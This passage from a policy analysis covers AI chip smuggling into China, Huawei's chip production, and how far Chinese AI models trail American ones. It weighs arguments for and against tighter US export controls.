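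There is some evidence of concentration. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) cites a June 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone that big Chinese companies were increasingly buying banned B300s directly rather than through intermediaries. Direct purchases would make it easier to assemble large clusters.

China's total compute is still spread across many companies. IFP estimates that two million H200s provide roughly the computing capacity of one laboratory the size of OpenAI. By that standard, the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count would supply fewer than two such laboratories, but many more Chinese companies share it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that China has far too many companies building foundation models, which spreads resources thin. The remark comes from a translated transcript in The Low Down (2026), a newsletter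 on Asian technology, and Liang has not confirmed it.

Fewer chips could force some Chinese developers to merge or give up. In that case, the leading developers might keep much of their training capacity while the weaker ones lost theirs.

### What could replace the lost chips?

#### Licensed H200s

Lawful imports could replace all the chips that smugglers bring in. IFP calculates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of 787,000 to one million H200s. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, the loss from closing both offshore routes would fall from 37% to about 30%, assuming IFP's forecast doesn't already count those chips.

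Making new H200s for China would also reduce American supply, because H200s and the more powerful B200s use the same type of scarce memory. IFP estimates that for each H200 made for China, the United States could lose 1.7 times that chip's processing performance in delayed B200s. Replacing smuggled chips with newly made licensed ones could therefore narrow the American lead both by supplying China and by delaying American B200s.

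#### Huawei's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is almost twice Epoch's central estimate of smuggling in 2025 and at least double the IFP estimate of Huawei's output that Feith cited. But much less than this total can replace Nvidia chips in training.

Half of the 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950PRs, which Huawei designed to process users' prompts and which use slower memory. About 510,000 of the others depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. These chips, though counted as domestic, would then also depend on memory that gets past export controls.

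Huawei's chips also lose more of their advertised speed in large training runs than Nvidia's do. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does 8 to 10 times as much training as one of Huawei's best chips, although its raw arithmetic is only about 5 times as fast. Applying the same discount to Huawei's whole output would cut it from 880,000 H100e to between 440,000 and 550,000.

Developers can still train a large model on Chinese chips. Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3, and could have lasted 33 days. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run lasted or how efficiently the chips ran. Independent tests place LongCat near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

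A training run the size of K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, compared with about five days on the same number of GB300s. The 950DT estimate could be from 33 to 146 days, depending mostly on breakdowns and how well the software uses the chips. Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 950DTs could support a whole K3-scale programme if a developer had them for much of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 in 2026, so one programme could require up to a third of them.

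Huawei's Horinger data center has a capacity of about 81,000 H100e, rising to 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). If a developer could use the entire site for training, it would have several times the capacity needed for K3.

#### From serving users to training

Developers can also protect training by serving fewer users. IFP writes that running finished models may account for up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. Suppose a company uses 30,000 chips for training and 60,000 for answering users. If it lost 30,000 chips, it could keep training on 30,000 by halving its service to users, and if it lost 45,000, it would have to cut that service by three-quarters.

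Closing the routes might then hurt revenue and slow the spread of AI through the economy before it affected the best models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that compute matters most in these areas. It treats AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on the available chips, and estimates that the United States had about ten times China's capacity for them.

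But Chinese companies have already made part of this shift. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips to answer users and save their Nvidia chips for training, according to a 2025 newsletter from Epoch AI. A company that has done this has few Nvidia chips left to move to training. Losing its smuggled chips would also hurt its training more than the national share of smuggled compute suggests.

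### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, ran one of the most careful comparisons. In April it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks, two of them not public, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). It used a statistical method from school testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4, which means its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. If V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than 90% of the time.

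V4 looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. Developers may choose tests their models do well on, and may also train their models to do well on well-known tests. On a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private programming test, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The same pattern appears in a wider comparison of open models, whose weights anyone can download. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tasks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Epoch AI's index of general capability has shown an average lag of four months since January 2026. Not all open models are Chinese, but most of the best ones in 2026 were.

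How Kimi K3 compares with American models depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the leading American models in a ranking of front-end coding, building what users see on a website. Government testers in Britain and the United States then had K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was therefore much weaker at hacking, though hacking is only one skill and the testers had a small set of tasks.

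Some measures give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage difference in test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These percentages cannot be converted into months, and they shrink as both countries' models approach full marks.

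In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

#### From compute to capability

These measurements provide a rough check on the delay formula. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, according to Epoch AI's import data, a gap of about 2.8 halvings. If this gap accounts for the eight-month lag that CAISI found, each halving of compute adds about three months to the lag.

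DeepSeek's reported view of its own position leads to a similar estimate. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that minutes of Liang's investor meeting put the company 12 to 18 months behind the leading American developers, with one-twentieth of their compute. A twentyfold gap is about 4.3 halvings, so each halving of compute corresponds to a lag of about three to four months.

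The 37% loss from closing both offshore routes is about two-thirds of a halving, so it would delay capability by two to three months. Rhodium Group's strict-enforcement scenario for 2027 doubles the American compute lead, which halves China's relative compute. By the same conversion, that would add about three or four months to the lag.

Two data points cannot establish a reliable relationship, and the countries differ in more than compute. The lag has also been stable. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, writes in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones. According to a summary by 4o4 AI, he was surprised that closed models did not pull further ahead, given the difference in compute.

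Distillation may partly explain Chinese companies' progress. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts said this was not the only explanation. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic.

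Two to three months is too low an estimate of the delay in capability if distillation has kept the lag short and American companies manage to prevent distillation in the future. Chinese developers would then have to discover more for themselves, and the experiments would take compute. The delay could move closer to the 9 to 13 months estimated for compute.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

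Liang's reported comments are the most direct. According to the minutes Zhang describes, he said that computing resources ultimately explain all the differences between the two countries in talent, models and applications. DeepSeek reportedly had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg could not verify the transcript that circulated online. But people told Fan and Li (2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*) that the company paused a second round of fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by reports about his comments. That reaction makes it more likely that at least some of the comments are genuine.

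He reportedly said that the largest models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all of its new funding on computing. The final training run for such a model, with 35 trillion tokens and the same efficiency as V3, would take 20,000 H100s about nine months. That would be a serious obstacle for a company that also has to run experiments.

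The cost is harder to understand. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $270 million, or five times that with experiments, which is still far less than the more than $7 billion DeepSeek had just raised. Liang may have assumed far more training data or meant the cost of buying and running a cluster at Chinese prices. Founders raising money also have a reason to emphasize how much they need.

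In the transcript, Liang says the main gap in post-training is high-quality labelled data, and that neither money nor chips limit how fast DeepSeek can expand that work. Changing the supply of smuggled chips would therefore have little effect on this gap.

Other companies describe different limits. Meituan said memory was the main bottleneck in training LongCat because its accelerators had less memory than an H800. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations about catching up. Because renting costs money, the efforts of Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba to rent chips abroad are perhaps better evidence of a shortage than any statement.

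### Does smuggling matter?

#### Serious, but not proof that controls fail

Grunewald considers smuggling a serious problem but disagrees that it makes the controls ineffective. The evidence fits both claims. Smuggled chips may make up a third of the compute inside China, yet Chinese developers still have far less compute than American developers. High resale prices in late 2026 also suggest that buyers could not easily get all the chips they wanted.

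The controls may be slowing China less than their supporters hope. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that smuggling chips and stealing technology could keep China's lag to one or two years instead of four or five. If compute doubles each year, China would have to lose 88% of its compute to fall three more years behind. Smuggled chips make up far less than that, so most of the difference would have to come from stolen technology or from other effects of a chip shortage.

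#### Closing the door

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants the United States to close the remaining gaps. He supports the November rule, which also reimposed restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. He expects Congress to pass more controls by the end of 2026, including a ban on selling Blackwells to China for at least 18 months. He would also end licensed sales. According to the legal publication Lawfare, he argues that the only sensible policy is to prohibit all exports of AI chips to China.

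His argument about consistency fits the numbers. Stopping the smuggling of 480,000 H100e a year would achieve little if the United States approved the export of a million H200s and Beijing accepted them. In an earlier analysis for CFR, he estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. IFP thinks the January rule permits at most a third of that number, so his estimate assumes a looser policy than the current one.

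Stopping all chip smuggling would delay China's total compute by only about a month in the first year, so the case for urgency is weaker if it concerns smuggling alone. The benefits would accumulate, and they would be larger if most of the smuggled chips go to leading developers. But limiting rentals would have a much bigger immediate effect.

#### Too small to matter

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e in smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's AI compute. Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" is therefore reasonable as a comparison with world compute, but it is misleading about training, because the same chips could have supported about 60 programmes the size of K3's.

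Pottinger (2026) told a House committee that access to advanced chips was China's central bottleneck. The private tests and Liang's reported comments fit this view better than the opposing view that the controls matter less because China is nearly level anyway. Jensen Huang, whose company has a large commercial interest in selling to China, said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" (quoted in Pottinger, 2026).

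#### Does pressure speed up China's chip industry?

A stronger objection is that closing the routes would push Chinese companies towards their own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that companies have started to train and run popular models on Chinese chips, and that this could eventually put China at the centre of AI development. Cunningham thinks restrictions slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design models more than whether they can build them.

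Huawei is benefiting. It expected revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Higher sales pay for research, and engineers who have to use Huawei's software will probably improve it. These effects could outlast any delay in training.

Huawei's chips are unlikely to offset the delay soon. Closing both routes would deprive China of about 3.3 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, almost four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand would not produce more chips immediately.

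SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But the dies still need high-bandwidth memory, the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

The gap in performance is also growing. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Pressure may well make China's chip industry larger than it otherwise would be, but for the next few years a Chinese developer that loses its Nvidia chips will mostly have to train more slowly or train smaller models.
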